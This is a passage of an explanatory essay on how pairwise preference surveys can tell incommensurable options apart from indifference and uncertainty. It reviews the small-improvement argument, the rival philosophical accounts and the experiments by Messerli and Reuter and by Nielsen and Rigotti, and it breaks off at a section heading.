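# Telling Incommensurability from Indifference and Uncertainty in Preference Surveys

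## What is incommensurability, and how does it differ from indifference and uncertainty?

Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. Philosophers have studied incommensurability mostly as a difficulty for theories of rational choice, which usually assume that a person can rank any two options. It is also a difficulty for the surveys in which economists, health researchers and companies that train AI systems on human judgements ask people to compare options two at a time. A respondent who declines to choose may find the two options exactly as good as each other, may have a preference without knowing what it is, or may find, after as much thought as she cares to give, that no ranking of the two is right. A survey that offers only one way to decline records all three as the same answer.

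Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), trace the contemporary notion of incommensurability to the 1980s work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who also gave the standard example. A person can become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. If she is indifferent, she ranks the careers exactly level, and any improvement to one of them, even a slightly larger office, makes her prefer it. If she is uncertain, she has, or may have, a definite ranking but doesn't know what it is, and she might find out by spending a year in each profession. If the careers are incommensurable, the larger office may not make her prefer either one, and she may still be unable to rank them after a year in each.

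*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a student in wartime France who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying at home with his elderly mother. Wang argues that the choice would still have been hard if the student could have predicted exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, because the difficulty lay in how to weigh one against the other.

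Much of economics and decision theory leaves no room for this state, because the standard models assume completeness, which means that a person prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. A utility function depends on that assumption because it gives each option a single number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Economists call preferences that break the assumption incomplete. Some also classify the phenomenon as "bounded rationality", which Wang thinks is unfair to people like Sartre's student, who made no mistake and lacked no relevant fact.

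Writers on the subject define their terms differently. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, counts six uses of "incommensurable" and would reserve the word for abstract values that have no common unit of measurement. This is close to the term's origin in the Pythagorean discovery that no ratio of whole numbers gives the diagonal of a unit square. Raz treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. The convention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* suits surveys best. It calls options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, and incomparable only when no positive relation of value holds between them. A positive relation describes how two things stand to each other ("better than"), not just how they fail to stand ("not better than"). Incommensurable options may therefore still be comparable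 in some less familiar way.

Incommensurability in this sense holds between options, and options that serve different values are not necessarily incommensurable. Wang compares a basket of three apples and four oranges with a basket of one apple and seven oranges. One shopper may be exactly indifferent between the baskets, and another may find them incommensurable. Apples and oranges differ in kind for both shoppers, but the shoppers have different preferences.

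### The small-improvement argument

Raz proposed a test for telling incommensurable options from equal ones. Take two options of which neither is better, and improve one of them a little. If the improved option is still not better than the other, the original two were not equal. Chang later named the reasoning the small-improvement argument. With A as the legal career, B as the musical career and A+ as the legal career with a somewhat higher salary, it runs as follows:

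1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, B is not better than A, and the two are not equally good.

Premise 1 excludes two of the three possibilities, leaving only equality. Suppose that A and B were equally good. Anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other, so A+, being better than A, would also be better than B. This contradicts premise 3, so A and B are not equally good.

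The same argument works with "preferred to" in place of "better than", and that version predates Raz's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hint of it appears in the work of the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, and a full version appears in that of R. Duncan Luce in 1958, who credited it to Howard Raiffa. The preference version is easier to test on ordinary people, and experimenters have done so.

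The derivation needs little beyond the transitivity of "better than", and critics mostly question the premises, including the claim that A is not better than B. A person who doesn't judge the legal career to be better may be unable to tell whether it is. She will then probably be unable to tell whether the slightly better-paid legal career is better either, and her two answers will look just like those of someone for whom the careers are incommensurable. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, raises the related objection that the argument does not separate strict incomparability from indeterminacy, which can arise because "better than" is vague. The test is therefore good evidence against indifference, provided the respondent really does prefer A+ to A, but much weaker evidence for incommensurability over the remaining possibilities.

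### A worked example

A small calculation makes the three states easier to keep apart. Give each career a score for income and a score for artistic satisfaction. The law, option A, scores 9 and 3. Music, option B, scores 4 and 8. Let w be the weight on income, so that artistic satisfaction has the weight 1 − w. The totals are then:

A: 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w

B: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

Suppose first that there is exactly one correct weight, 0.5, and that the person knows it. Both careers total 6, so she is indifferent. If law's income score rises from 9 to 9.1, its total becomes 6.05, making it the better career. Indifference is fragile here because, with everything else held fixed, the careers tie only if law's income score is exactly 9.

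Now suppose that no single weight is correct and that every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, think this is the usual situation when a comparison involves several criteria, since nothing fixes the rate of exchange between them. The totals at three of the permissible weights are:

| Option | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 |
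|---|---|---|---|
| B: music (4, 8) | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| A: law (9, 3) | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| A with income raised to 10 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| A with income raised to 12 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 8.4 |

Music is ahead at the lowest weight, and law is ahead at the highest. Raising law's income score to 10 increases its total at every weight, but music is still ahead at 0.4. Raising the score to 12 puts law ahead at every weight, which makes it the better career. Neither career is ahead at every weight when law's income score is between about 7.3 and 11.5. Incommensurable options therefore need not be nearly equal, and a large enough improvement in one of them ends the incommensurability.

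The calculation also shows that whether an improvement counts as "small" depends on the range of permissible weights. If the weights ran only from 0.49 to 0.51, an income score of 9.3 would be enough to put the law ahead at all of them. An experimenter who improved the law by a whole point would see respondents switch to it and wrongly conclude that they had been indifferent.

In a case of uncertainty, by contrast, there is one correct weight between 0.4 and 0.6, but the person does not know what it is. If it is 0.45, music is better by 6.2 to 5.7, whether or not she ever finds out, and raising law's income score to 10 still leaves music narrowly ahead. If it is 0.48, the same improvement puts law ahead. She cannot tell which ranking is correct, so in both cases she can truthfully answer "I don't know which is better" before and after the improvement.

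Her position still differs from incommensurability because she can have a reason to bet on one of the careers. If she thinks each weight in the range is equally likely to be the correct one, the improved law career has an expected total of 6.5, against 6 for music, which favors betting on law. A person for whom all the weights are permissible has no such reason to bet, because there is no correct weight. To tell the two states apart, a survey needs evidence of this difference, in addition to finding that a small improvement did not change the respondent's preference.

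### "A is better" and "I prefer A"

Some survey questions ask which option is better, and others ask which one the respondent prefers. A respondent can answer the two differently. "The law is the better career" is a claim about the careers, so if one person asserts it and another denies it, either at least one of them is wrong or the question has no definite answer. "I prefer the law" describes the speaker, so two people with opposite preferences do not contradict each other.

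A person can therefore judge that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, yet still strongly want to be a clarinettist. Her preferences over the pair are complete even though she regards the options as incommensurable. Conversely, somebody may accept that one charity does more good than another and feel no inclination towards either. Incommensurability (which concerns value) and incomplete preferences (which concern attitude) often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

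What the small-improvement test can show depends on whether the question asks which option a respondent prefers or which she thinks is better. A respondent who says "I prefer neither" both before and after one option is slightly improved has given evidence that her preference is incomplete, or that she is uncertain about it. She has not said anything about which option is better. A person can likewise be unsure which of two careers is better or unsure which one she wants.

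### What makes hard comparisons hard

Philosophers agree fairly widely that some comparisons work as the small-improvement argument describes, but they disagree about why. What an honest respondent should answer depends in part on which explanation is right.

Raz accepted that, as it appears, none of the three familiar relations holds between the legal and the musical career, and he concluded that the careers are incomparable. He thought a person choosing between them still has guidance, because there are good reasons for each career and reason supports either choice.

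Chang draws a different conclusion from the same cases. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she opens by asking whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She answers that they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her argument begins with an imaginary line of sculptors that runs from Michelangelo down to someone plainly worse than Mozart, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Several philosophers have attacked that step, and it is fair to ask whether many small differences could together make a pair incomparable even if no single one does.

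A second argument from Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* applies directly to questionnaires. She imagines someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". Given two identical bowls of ice cream, this person would call them incomparable in taste, having no notion of "equally good". This person mistakes a short list of relations for the full one, and people who recognise three relations may be making the same mistake about a fourth.

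John Broome thinks all incommensurability is vagueness. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, he compares "better than" with "redder than". Some purples are definitely less red than a given orange, some reds are definitely redder, and there is no definite answer for some shades in between. On the theory of vagueness he uses, a vague expression can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. In the example of the two careers, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is one way of making "better" precise. At each weight, one career is better or the two are equal, but no single verdict holds at every weight.

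Broome used to support this view with what he called the collapsing principle. It says that if A is definitely not better than B, but it is not definite that B is not better than A, then B is definitely better. He now concedes that the principle has exceptions. In Luke Elson's counterexample, a traveller prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and cares about nothing else. France is a borderline case of a large country and Ireland is definitely not large. Ireland is therefore definitely not the better destination, but France is not definitely better than Ireland. Broome's remaining case rests partly on gradation. As the journey to Britain becomes safer, the case for Sartre's student to leave seems to grow steadily stronger. Vagueness accommodates this more easily than a range of risk levels at which leaving is definitely neither better nor worse than staying.

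Chang replies in the same volume that stipulation can settle a vague question but not a hard comparison. If it is vague whether a man is bald, one may decide to call him bald, and no question remains. But if a teacher cannot say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, declaring that Timmy's is leaves open how the paintings compare. The reply seems right about how such cases strike people. Whether it refutes Broome is less clear, and Chang acknowledges that most writers on the subject favour some form of indeterminacy.

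Hájek and Rabinowicz define value in terms of preference. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in every permissible preference ordering, so people ought to prefer it. Two options are equally good if they tie in every such ordering. If the permissible orderings disagree, the options are incommensurable, and a person may prefer either. Incommensurability also comes in degrees. If all the weights in the worked example count equally, law ranks above music on half of them at the start, on about 73 per cent when its income score is 10, and on all of them at 12. Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option "almost better" when this share is close to 100 per cent, and they suspect that people easily mistake "almost better" for "better". Some confident survey answers could reflect this mistake.

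Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that their structure is nearly the same as Broome's. A defender of vagueness can read each of their orderings as a way of making "better" precise instead of as a permissible preference, and the choice between the two readings cannot be settled by calculation.

On the epistemic view, there is no third state. Either one career is better or the two are equally good, and we cannot tell which. Wang calls this a minority position, and Sartre's student is the obvious case against it, since full knowledge of the consequences would not have helped him. But its defenders can answer that the student did not know the correct weight, which he could not have learned from any facts about the war. The study of language has also provided support for denying incomparability. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability* (2023), argue that whenever a comparative expression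 applies to two things, one is at least as good (or as tall, or as creative) as the other. Some of their arguments depend on the principle that a good thing is always better than a thing that is not good. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, answer those arguments and conclude that incomparability remains possible.

When a survey asks which of the two careers is better, three of the five accounts would have a well-informed respondent give the same answer, but those three part ways over whether "I cannot compare these" would also be accurate:

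| Account | What holds between the careers | Accurate answer | Is "I cannot compare these" accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | No positive relation of value | Neither is better, and they are not equally good | Yes |
| Parity | A fourth relation | Neither is better, and they are not equally good | No, they are comparable |
| Vagueness | One of the three familiar relations, but it is indeterminate which | There is no definite answer | Only loosely |
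| Several permissible rankings | People may prefer either | Neither is better, and they are not equally good | Misleading, since the respondent can rank them |
| Epistemic view | One of the three familiar relations, but we cannot tell which | I do not know | Only in the sense of "I cannot tell" |

The same respondent has more freedom when asked which career she prefers. If several rankings are permissible, she can prefer music while denying that it is better, so a survey could collect a firm preference from every participant about a pair of options that are in fact incommensurable. On the epistemic view she can also have a firm preference, but it may be for the worse career. Few respondents will hold any of these theories, so ticking "I cannot compare these" shows that a person rejects the other answers offered, not that she sides with Raz against Chang. The exact meaning of her response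 depends on what those other answers were.

The same answer can also arise because the question does not specify the respect in which to compare the options. Comparisons are always made in some respect, and two careers that are incomparable in how well they make a life go may be easy to rank for financial security, as Chang notes. Without a specified respect, one respondent may answer about money and another about a whole life.

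A respondent may also refuse to compare two things because the comparison itself offends her. Raz thought that some relationships require this refusal. Suppose somebody offers a woman a large sum to leave her spouse for a month. On Raz's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, she would not be acting against reason if she took the money, but if she does not regard companionship and money as incommensurable, she has chosen a kind of life in which she is incapable of companionship. Chang is suspicious of the example because incomparability is symmetric, whereas people who will not trade a friendship for money generally rank the friendship far above the money, at least up to some very large sum. She calls such cases "emphatic comparability", and respondents in them who say that they cannot compare the two are reporting a strong preference.

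## Do ordinary people treat hard comparisons differently from equal ones?

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own intuitions for the premises of the small-improvement argument. In *Hard Cases of Comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2017) put the same questions to people outside philosophy, and they describe their study as the first empirical investigation of the subject. They call a comparison hard for a person who ranks neither option above the other, even after one of them is slightly improved. If the person ranks the improved option higher, they call the comparison easy and infer that the two original options were equally good.

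The 196 respondents in the first study came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A random 99 imagined choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and a successful career as an artist. The other 97 imagined choosing between successful legal careers at two New York firms, Smith & Partners and Jones & Partners. Everyone could answer that one option was better than the other, worse, or "neither better nor worse". The next question added two days of holiday to one option (the legal career, or the job at Smith & Partners) and offered the same three answers.

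Of the 97 people who compared the law firms, 92 began with "neither better nor worse". When Smith & Partners offered the extra holiday, 78 of those 92 called it better, and nine (9.8 per cent) kept their first answer. Of the people who compared law with art, 42 began with "neither better nor worse", and 33 of them (78.6 per cent) kept that answer when law came with the holiday. Chance is very unlikely to produce so large a difference.

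The other 57 people who compared law with art said from the start that one career was better. This comparison, a version of Raz's standard example, was therefore a hard choice for only about a third of the people who made it.

A second study replaced the careers with ways of spending free time. Of 105 people who compared going out with friends to doing sports, each once a week, 41 ranked neither higher, and 60 per cent of those 41 kept that answer when going out came with an extra dollar. Another 104 people compared two fitness clubs. Of those who at first ranked neither club higher, 77.4 per cent came to prefer the one offered with an extra dollar. The difference between the two groups is smaller than in the career study, but it is in the same direction and statistically significant.

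### The third question and negative transitivity

Still answering "neither better nor worse" after one option is improved counts against indifference only if the respondent thinks the improved option is better than the original. Messerli and Reuter therefore also asked whether the legal career with the extra holiday was better than the same career without it. Of the 33 people who had twice ranked neither law nor art higher, 20 (60.6 per cent) said it was. In the leisure study the figure was 70.8 per cent, or about 17 people out of 24. So roughly a fifth of those who compared law with art, and a sixth of those who compared friends with sports, gave all three answers that the small-improvement argument requires.

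Messerli and Reuter describe these people as violating transitivity, which is easy to misread. Transitivity in its familiar form means that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Write A for the legal career, A+ for the legal career with extra holiday and B for the artistic career. The respondents made only one judgement of "better", that A+ is better than A, so the familiar rule has nothing to link together. What they broke is a different rule, negative transitivity, which does the same for "not better than":

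1. A+ is not better than B.
2. B is not better than A.
3. Therefore A+ is not better than A.

They accepted the first two lines and rejected the third.

Preferences that fit a single numerical scale must obey negative transitivity. If A+ scores no higher than B, and B scores no higher than A, then A+ can't score higher than A. Incomplete preferences can break this rule. In the earlier example of law and music, raising law's income score from 9 to 10 put the improved legal career ahead of the original at every permissible weight. Music was ahead of the improved career at a weight of 0.4 but behind the original at 0.6, so it was neither worse than the improved career nor better than the original. Someone who does these sums correctly will therefore break negative transitivity. She will still obey ordinary transitivity, because if one career is ahead of a second at every weight, and the second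 is ahead of a third at every weight, the first is ahead of the third at every weight.

A "yes" to the third question is therefore no evidence that a respondent reasons badly. Messerli and Reuter note that the rule is the negative one, yet they write that people show "at least some form of irrationality" if transitive reasoning is at the heart of rationality. They leave the matter to normative theory.

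A more serious charge is that such a person will lose money. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, describe such an argument by the philosopher Martin Peterson. Suppose she swaps A+ for B, and then B for A. Neither swap gives her something she thinks worse than what she gave up. But she now holds A, and since she prefers A+, she will pay a little to get it back, and the cycle can then start again. However, her preferences allow those swaps without requiring them, so she can protect herself by refusing A once she has held A+.

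### Importance, and the order of the questions

About 40 per cent of the people who found law and art a hard choice did not call the extra holiday an improvement in the third question. Reuter and Messerli suspected that the importance of the decision made a difference. They asked 151 people to name two drinks, two events or two university courses where they "could not tell" which was better, and then offered a 5 per cent discount on one of the two. In another study, 161 people named two foreign countries and imagined living in one of them for either one year or 25 years, with an extra dollar a week in one country. The last column of the table comes from a separate group of 103 people, who answered only the final question.

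| Pair | Improvement | Still ranked neither higher | Of these, called the improved option better than its original | Called it better when asked nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drinks | 5% discount | 21 (38%) | 6 (29%) | 85% |
| Two events | 5% discount | 14 (37%) | 3 (21%) | 91% |
| Two courses of study | 5% discount | 29 (51%) | 17 (59%) | 89% |
| Two countries, one year | $1 a week | 39 (47%) | 13 (33%) | not asked |
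| Two countries, 25 years | $1 a week | 42 (54%) | 22 (52%) | not asked |

A majority called the improved option better than its original only for the courses and the 25-year stay. Reuter and Messerli conclude that most people break negative transitivity only when a hard choice is important. The evidence for this is weak. The p-value is 0.035 for the difference between courses and drinks and 0.022 for the difference between courses and events, but the usual correction for three comparisons requires a value below about 0.017. The p-value for the difference between the two lengths of stay is 0.084.

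The size of the improvement also varied along with importance, and respondents may have been reacting to that. As Reuter and Messerli acknowledge, a 5 per cent discount saves a few cents on a cup of tea and perhaps thousands of dollars on a degree. They meant the study of countries to remove such differences, but a dollar a week comes to $52 over one year and $1,300 over 25.

The effect of question order is much larger. When people answered only the final question, between 85 and 91 per cent said that a discounted drink, event or course was better than the same thing at full price. Among people who had just worked through a hard choice, between 21 and 59 per cent said so. Few people can be indifferent to paying less for the same drink, so the earlier questions must have affected answers to the final one.

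Reuter and Messerli explain this with an idea from the philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh, who argues that people often sort options into "clumps", as a teacher sorts essays into As and Bs. Two essays with the same grade count as equal for that purpose, even if a finer scale would separate them. Someone who has just decided that a small discount doesn't matter when choosing between tea and coffee may keep ignoring it when comparing tea with cheaper tea.

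If most people value a little extra holiday when asked about it alone, then the order effect probably makes the career study's figure of 60.6 per cent an underestimate of how many respondents held all three judgements. But if answers carry over from the second question to the third, they may also carry over from the first to the second, which would inflate the number who kept "neither better nor worse" for law and art. The comparison of law firms reduces this concern, because only a tenth of those respondents repeated their answer, but doesn't remove it, because repeating an answer is more tempting when the new question is difficult. A survey could avoid the problem by asking different people about the improvement, or by asking about it first.

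The clumps are also a rival explanation for some hard cases. A respondent who sorts law and art into the same broad grade, and sees that two days of holiday don't change the grade, is treating the careers as equal on a coarse scale, which is closer to indifference than to incommensurability.

### A test for strict incomparability

Messerli and Reuter also tried to find out whether hard cases are strictly incomparable or "roughly comparable", their label for both Chang's parity and the rough equality proposed by Derek Parfit and James Griffin. They reason that if two careers are strictly incomparable, no amount of holiday will make them comparable, so a person who takes the legal job once it offers enough holiday must be choosing it for the holiday. People who care more about holidays should then need fewer extra days, giving a negative correlation between how much people care about holidays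 and how many extra days they need. If the careers are roughly comparable, Messerli and Reuter expect little or no correlation, because the number of days will mostly depend on how rough the comparison is.

Messerli and Reuter asked 155 people to compare a career in law with one in architecture, and 71 ranked neither higher. About half of the 71 stated how many extra days of holiday a law firm would have to offer to win them over, on a scale from 0 to 21, and the rest did the same for an architecture firm. All 71 then rated how important holidays were to them. The correlation between the number of days and the importance rating was −0.07, which Messerli and Reuter take as support for rough comparability.

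This support is weak because a sample of 71 can reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.33 or stronger in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with a moderate negative correlation of the kind strict incomparability is supposed to produce.

The reasoning behind the test is also doubtful, because we would expect a negative correlation even if the careers were comparable. In the law and music example, law trailed by one point at the weight least favorable to it. Suppose each extra day of holiday adds 0.1 points to law's total for one person and 0.2 points for another. The first person needs 11 days before law is ahead at every weight, and the second needs only six. Caring more about holidays lowers the number of days required, whether or not the careers were comparable at the start. The absence of a correlation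 may just mean that a single rating of the importance of holidays is a poor measure of what one more day is worth to someone.

Someone who believes in strict incomparability might also have wanted to answer that no number of days would be enough, but the scale stopped at 21.

A person who is exactly indifferent between two careers, and likes holidays at all, should need only one extra day of holiday to choose either one. Respondents in the same study asked for an average of 9.1 days. They asked for 11.4 days for a law firm and 7.0 for an architecture firm, although two equally good careers should require the same inducement. One explanation is that many respondents leaned towards architecture without thinking it better, which is possible if incommensurability comes in degrees. Some may also have been bargaining.

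### Are people unwilling to toss a coin over a hard choice?

The philosopher Peter Schaber claims that people will toss a coin between two equally good options without hesitation, but will think it inappropriate when the options are only roughly equal. Chang makes a related claim, that a person facing a hard choice ought to commit herself to one of the options, which she cannot do by tossing a coin. If Schaber were right, a survey could also separate indifference from incommensurability by asking respondents whether they would toss a coin to decide.

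Reuter and Messerli tested this with 146 people, again using the drinks, events and courses. They sorted respondents by whether the discount had changed their answer, and asked whether flipping a coin would be an appropriate way to choose between the original two options. Of the 64 people for whom the choice was hard, 37 (58 per cent) said it would be, compared with 53 of the 82 (65 per cent) for whom the options seemed equal. The difference was not significant for any of the three kinds of choice, or when the coin question came before the discount. Samples of this size could miss a real gap of 20 percentage points, but the results do count against Schaber's claim that people generally reject the coin in hard cases.

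The stakes made more difference. In the study of countries, 75 per cent of respondents accepted a coin toss for a one-year stay, compared with 50 per cent for a 25-year stay. One person who rejected the coin toss in the earlier study wrote, "Can't leave a major decision to random chance."

Earlier work on medical dilemmas had supported the same conclusion. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In one, a hospital had one free intensive-care place and two crash victims who needed it, a 69-year-old woman and the 32-year-old man who had caused the accident. Of the students asked to judge the arguments for saving each patient, 59 per cent thought them equally strong, but only 17 per cent of a separate group asked to choose what to do favored tossing a coin. The gap disappeared for a choice between a play and a concert, where 42 per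 cent found the arguments equally strong and 52 per cent accepted a coin toss.

Keren and Teigen then replaced the two patients with two middle-aged women and gave no information that could favor either, making the options about as equal as a questionnaire can make them. Students saw both this version and the original, in either order, and half of them rated how acceptable a coin toss was in each. Among those who saw the version with the two women first, the average rating for that version was 3.0 out of 10, about the same as the 3.3 that the original received from those who saw it first. People can thus refuse to toss a coin even when the comparison is not hard.

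The two versions got very different ratings when they came second. A coin toss between the two women scored 5.5, while one between the young man and the older woman scored 1.7. People seem to find chance more acceptable between matched options than between very different ones, but they show this only when they can compare the two cases. Reuter and Messerli compared answers from different people, each of whom had considered one pair, so they could have missed a distinction like this.

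Wording also affects the answers. In another of Keren and Teigen's experiments, 30 per cent of students would toss a coin to decide which patient to save, 67 per cent would use "a random device", and 78 per cent would give the patients an equal chance. So a respondent who rejects a coin toss may not object to leaving the choice to chance.

Accepting a coin toss doesn't show that someone is indifferent either. In *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, Shao (2025) describes a diner who visited two restaurants years ago and liked only one, but has forgotten which. Tossing a coin gives her the same chance of a good meal as any other method, and Shao argues that she will regret a bad meal less if she tosses. She is uncertain rather than indifferent, because she would choose the restaurant she liked if she remembered which it was. People may therefore accept a coin toss whether they are indifferent,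 uncertain, or find the options incommensurable.

None of this refutes Chang, since people may toss coins when they shouldn't. Reuter and Messerli reply that the need to identify with a decision appears to depend on how important the decision is, not on whether the options are hard to compare. Their reply fits the results for one year and 25 years abroad, though Chang could answer that a person who tosses a coin over two drinks has only passed up a small chance to commit herself.

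### Could the respondents have been unsure?

The main limitation of both papers is that respondents had to answer "neither better nor worse" whether they thought the options equally good, could not compare them, or were not sure which was better. Messerli and Reuter inferred the difference between hard and easy cases from how answers changed across questions, not from respondents' own reports.

Uncertainty can produce the same pattern. Someone who doesn't know how much weight income should get may be unable to rank law and music, either before or after a small improvement to law. She can still rank two law firms that differ only in their holidays, because the firm with more holiday is better whatever the correct weight on income is. For the same reason, she can be certain that the improved legal career is better than the original. She will then give all three answers that Messerli and Reuter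 take as the mark of a hard case, without finding the careers incommensurable.

Messerli and Reuter consider the objection that people might be unsure how each career would turn out, which is harder to predict for law and art than for two law firms. They reply that the leisure study gave a similar result, even though most people know what going out with friends and doing sports are like. The share who kept their answer did fall, from 79 per cent in the career study to 60 per cent in the leisure study, as one would expect if some respondents in the career study had been unsure about the facts. But each group had about 40 people, and the leisure study used a dollar in place of two days of holiday, so the fall is weak evidence either way.

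People might also be unsure of their own preferences. Messerli and Reuter grant that the two options could at first be too close for respondents to tell which they prefer, but they think it implausible that most would still be unable to tell after one option had improved. This assumes that the uncertainty is small compared with two days of holiday. Someone who has no idea whether she would be happier as a lawyer or an artist still won't know if one of the careers comes with two more days off. The objection applies more strongly to the second paper than to the first, because participants in the second had to name pairs where they "could not tell" which option was better, which is a natural way to describe uncertainty.

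The wording didn't make clear whether people were reporting a preference or a judgement of value. Messerli and Reuter wanted respondents to answer from their own preferences, so they told them to imagine facing the choice themselves. But the question was "How would you evaluate your situation?", and the possible answers used "better" and "worse". Someone who would much rather be an artist, but didn't think art was the better career, could truthfully have chosen "neither better nor worse" both times.

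Messerli and Reuter expected their results to be easy to replicate, but no other team appears to have repeated the experiments. The closest to a replication is their own second paper, where a smaller share of people, between 37 and 54 per cent, kept their answer after the improvement. That could be because many people, asked to name two drinks, named two they liked equally. All the choices were hypothetical, and Reuter and Messerli accept that decisions with real consequences, such as getting the coffee and going without the tea, would provide better evidence.

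Later work in psychology has taken up the idea without running the same test. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that everyday decisions about jobs, apartments and cameras involve values with no common scale. They imagine a university choosing between a candidate with a better research record and one with better teaching ratings. If nothing determines how much teaching ability makes up for a weaker research record, the selectors have to decide on one of the two and ignore the other. On this view, the 57 people who readily ranked law and art may have ranked them on a single ground, such as income, without weighing everything that mattered to them.

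## What happens when respondents may answer that they cannot compare?

Messerli and Reuter offered only one answer to people who ranked neither career higher. A handful of experimenters have addressed this problem by offering separate answers for "equally good" and "I can't say". Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people to compare gambles two at a time and offered four answers. The first two were "I rank Gamble 1 above Gamble 2" and its reverse, which Nielsen and Rigotti interpret as preferences. They interpret the third, "I rank Gambles 1 and 2 exactly the same", as indifference, and the fourth, "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2", as incompleteness.

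The 639 people in the main sample were Americans who take part in online studies for pay. Each gamble paid one sum if the Merriam-Webster dictionary's Word of the Day, three days later, was not a verb, and another sum if it was. The gamble (14, 2), for example, paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Participants saw a list of 30 earlier words, ten of them verbs, but nobody told them the proportion. They compared two gambles, (9, 11) and (14, 2), with each gamble on a list of 25. Some started with (9, 11) and others with (14, 2). The list included both gambles, so everyone also compared each of them with itself. Everyone made these 50 comparisons twice, once with all four answers available and once with only the first two, in random order.

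### How to pay someone who says "I don't know"

Economists distrust answers that have no consequences for the participant, so they usually pick one of her choices at random and give her what she chose. If she says she doesn't know, she has chosen nothing, and whatever the experimenter gives her instead becomes a reason to give that answer or avoid it. Suppose one gamble pays $10 if a particular word is a verb, another pays $10 if it is not, and the experimenter tosses a coin between them when she says she doesn't know. The toss gives her exactly a 50 per cent chance of $10, however likely the word is to be a verb. A person who dislikes unknown odds might say "I don't know" just to get the coin toss.

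Nielsen and Rigotti avoided the problem by never paying out on the comparisons that offered four answers. They told participants that an algorithm would learn from their answers which gambles they liked, then choose for them in another comparison they would never see. The algorithm used stated preferences and "exactly the same" answers, but not "I don't know" answers. A participant who knew her ranking therefore had a reason to state it, because doing so would help the algorithm choose better for her. If she didn't know, she had a reason to say so, because a guess might lead it to choose worse.

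The experiment used two algorithms. One estimated how much the participant disliked risk and predicted whether she would choose (14, 2) or (9, 5). The other began with ten random gambles in a "better" set and ten in a "worse" set. Each block had a reference gamble that stayed the same throughout. Whenever she preferred another gamble to it, the algorithm added a gamble paying at least a dollar more in both cases to the better set, replacing one already there. At the end, the experimenters picked one of the two sets at random. She received the reference gamble if they picked the worse set, or a gamble drawn from the better set if they picked that one.

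Participants could in principle manipulate either version. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that someone who believed the better set started out full of excellent gambles would avoid saying that anything beat the reference gamble, because each such answer would push one of them out. Even a participant with accurate beliefs could gain a little by lying. Suppose she puts the chance of a verb at one third and cares only about the average payout. To her, (9, 11) is worth $9.67 and (10, 8) is worth $9.33. If she falsely says she prefers (10, 8), then (11, 9), worth $10.33, may replace a random gamble worth $10 on average. She would gain an average of 33 cents on a gamble she has one chance in 20 of receiving, but few people would work this out or bother to pursue it.

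A bigger weakness is that under this second algorithm, neither "I don't know" nor "I prefer the reference gamble" affected payment. A participant who preferred the reference gamble but didn't want to think about it lost nothing by claiming not to know. The algorithm removed the worst distortions, but it gave people only a weak reason to answer carefully.

Nielsen and Rigotti rely instead on signs that people answered honestly. The two algorithms had different loopholes, yet "I don't know" made up 2.6 per cent of answers under one and 2.7 per cent under the other. When one gamble paid more in both cases, 89 per cent of answers ranked it higher. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who never said "I don't know" gave distrust of the algorithm as the reason. Explaining the method did seem to discourage some people from giving that answer, though. When another 166 participants had to read a description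 of the statistical estimation, 31 per cent said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 41 per cent of those who could choose whether to read more (p = 0.071). Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, have since designed a payment rule that does reward honesty, and they use it to detect an inability to rank from people's choices instead of asking about it.

### Many people, few answers

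In the main sample, 39 per cent of participants answered "I don't know" at least once. These participants gave that answer in an average of 3.3 of their 50 comparisons, and nobody gave it in more than 17. It made up 2.1 per cent of answers in comparisons with (9, 11) and 3.3 per cent in comparisons with (14, 2). "Exactly the same" made up 4.5 per cent of answers in both blocks, excluding comparisons of a gamble with itself.

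That order is a little surprising, as Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge, because an exact tie ought to be rarer than incommensurability, as the example of law and music showed. Exact ties in their list may partly explain it. Anyone who puts the chance of a verb at one third and works out average payouts will find that (9, 11), (8, 13) and (5, 19) are all worth $9.67. Other people may have said "exactly the same" when they meant "close enough", which would fit Hsieh's idea of clumps.

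### Is "I don't know" a different answer from "exactly the same"?

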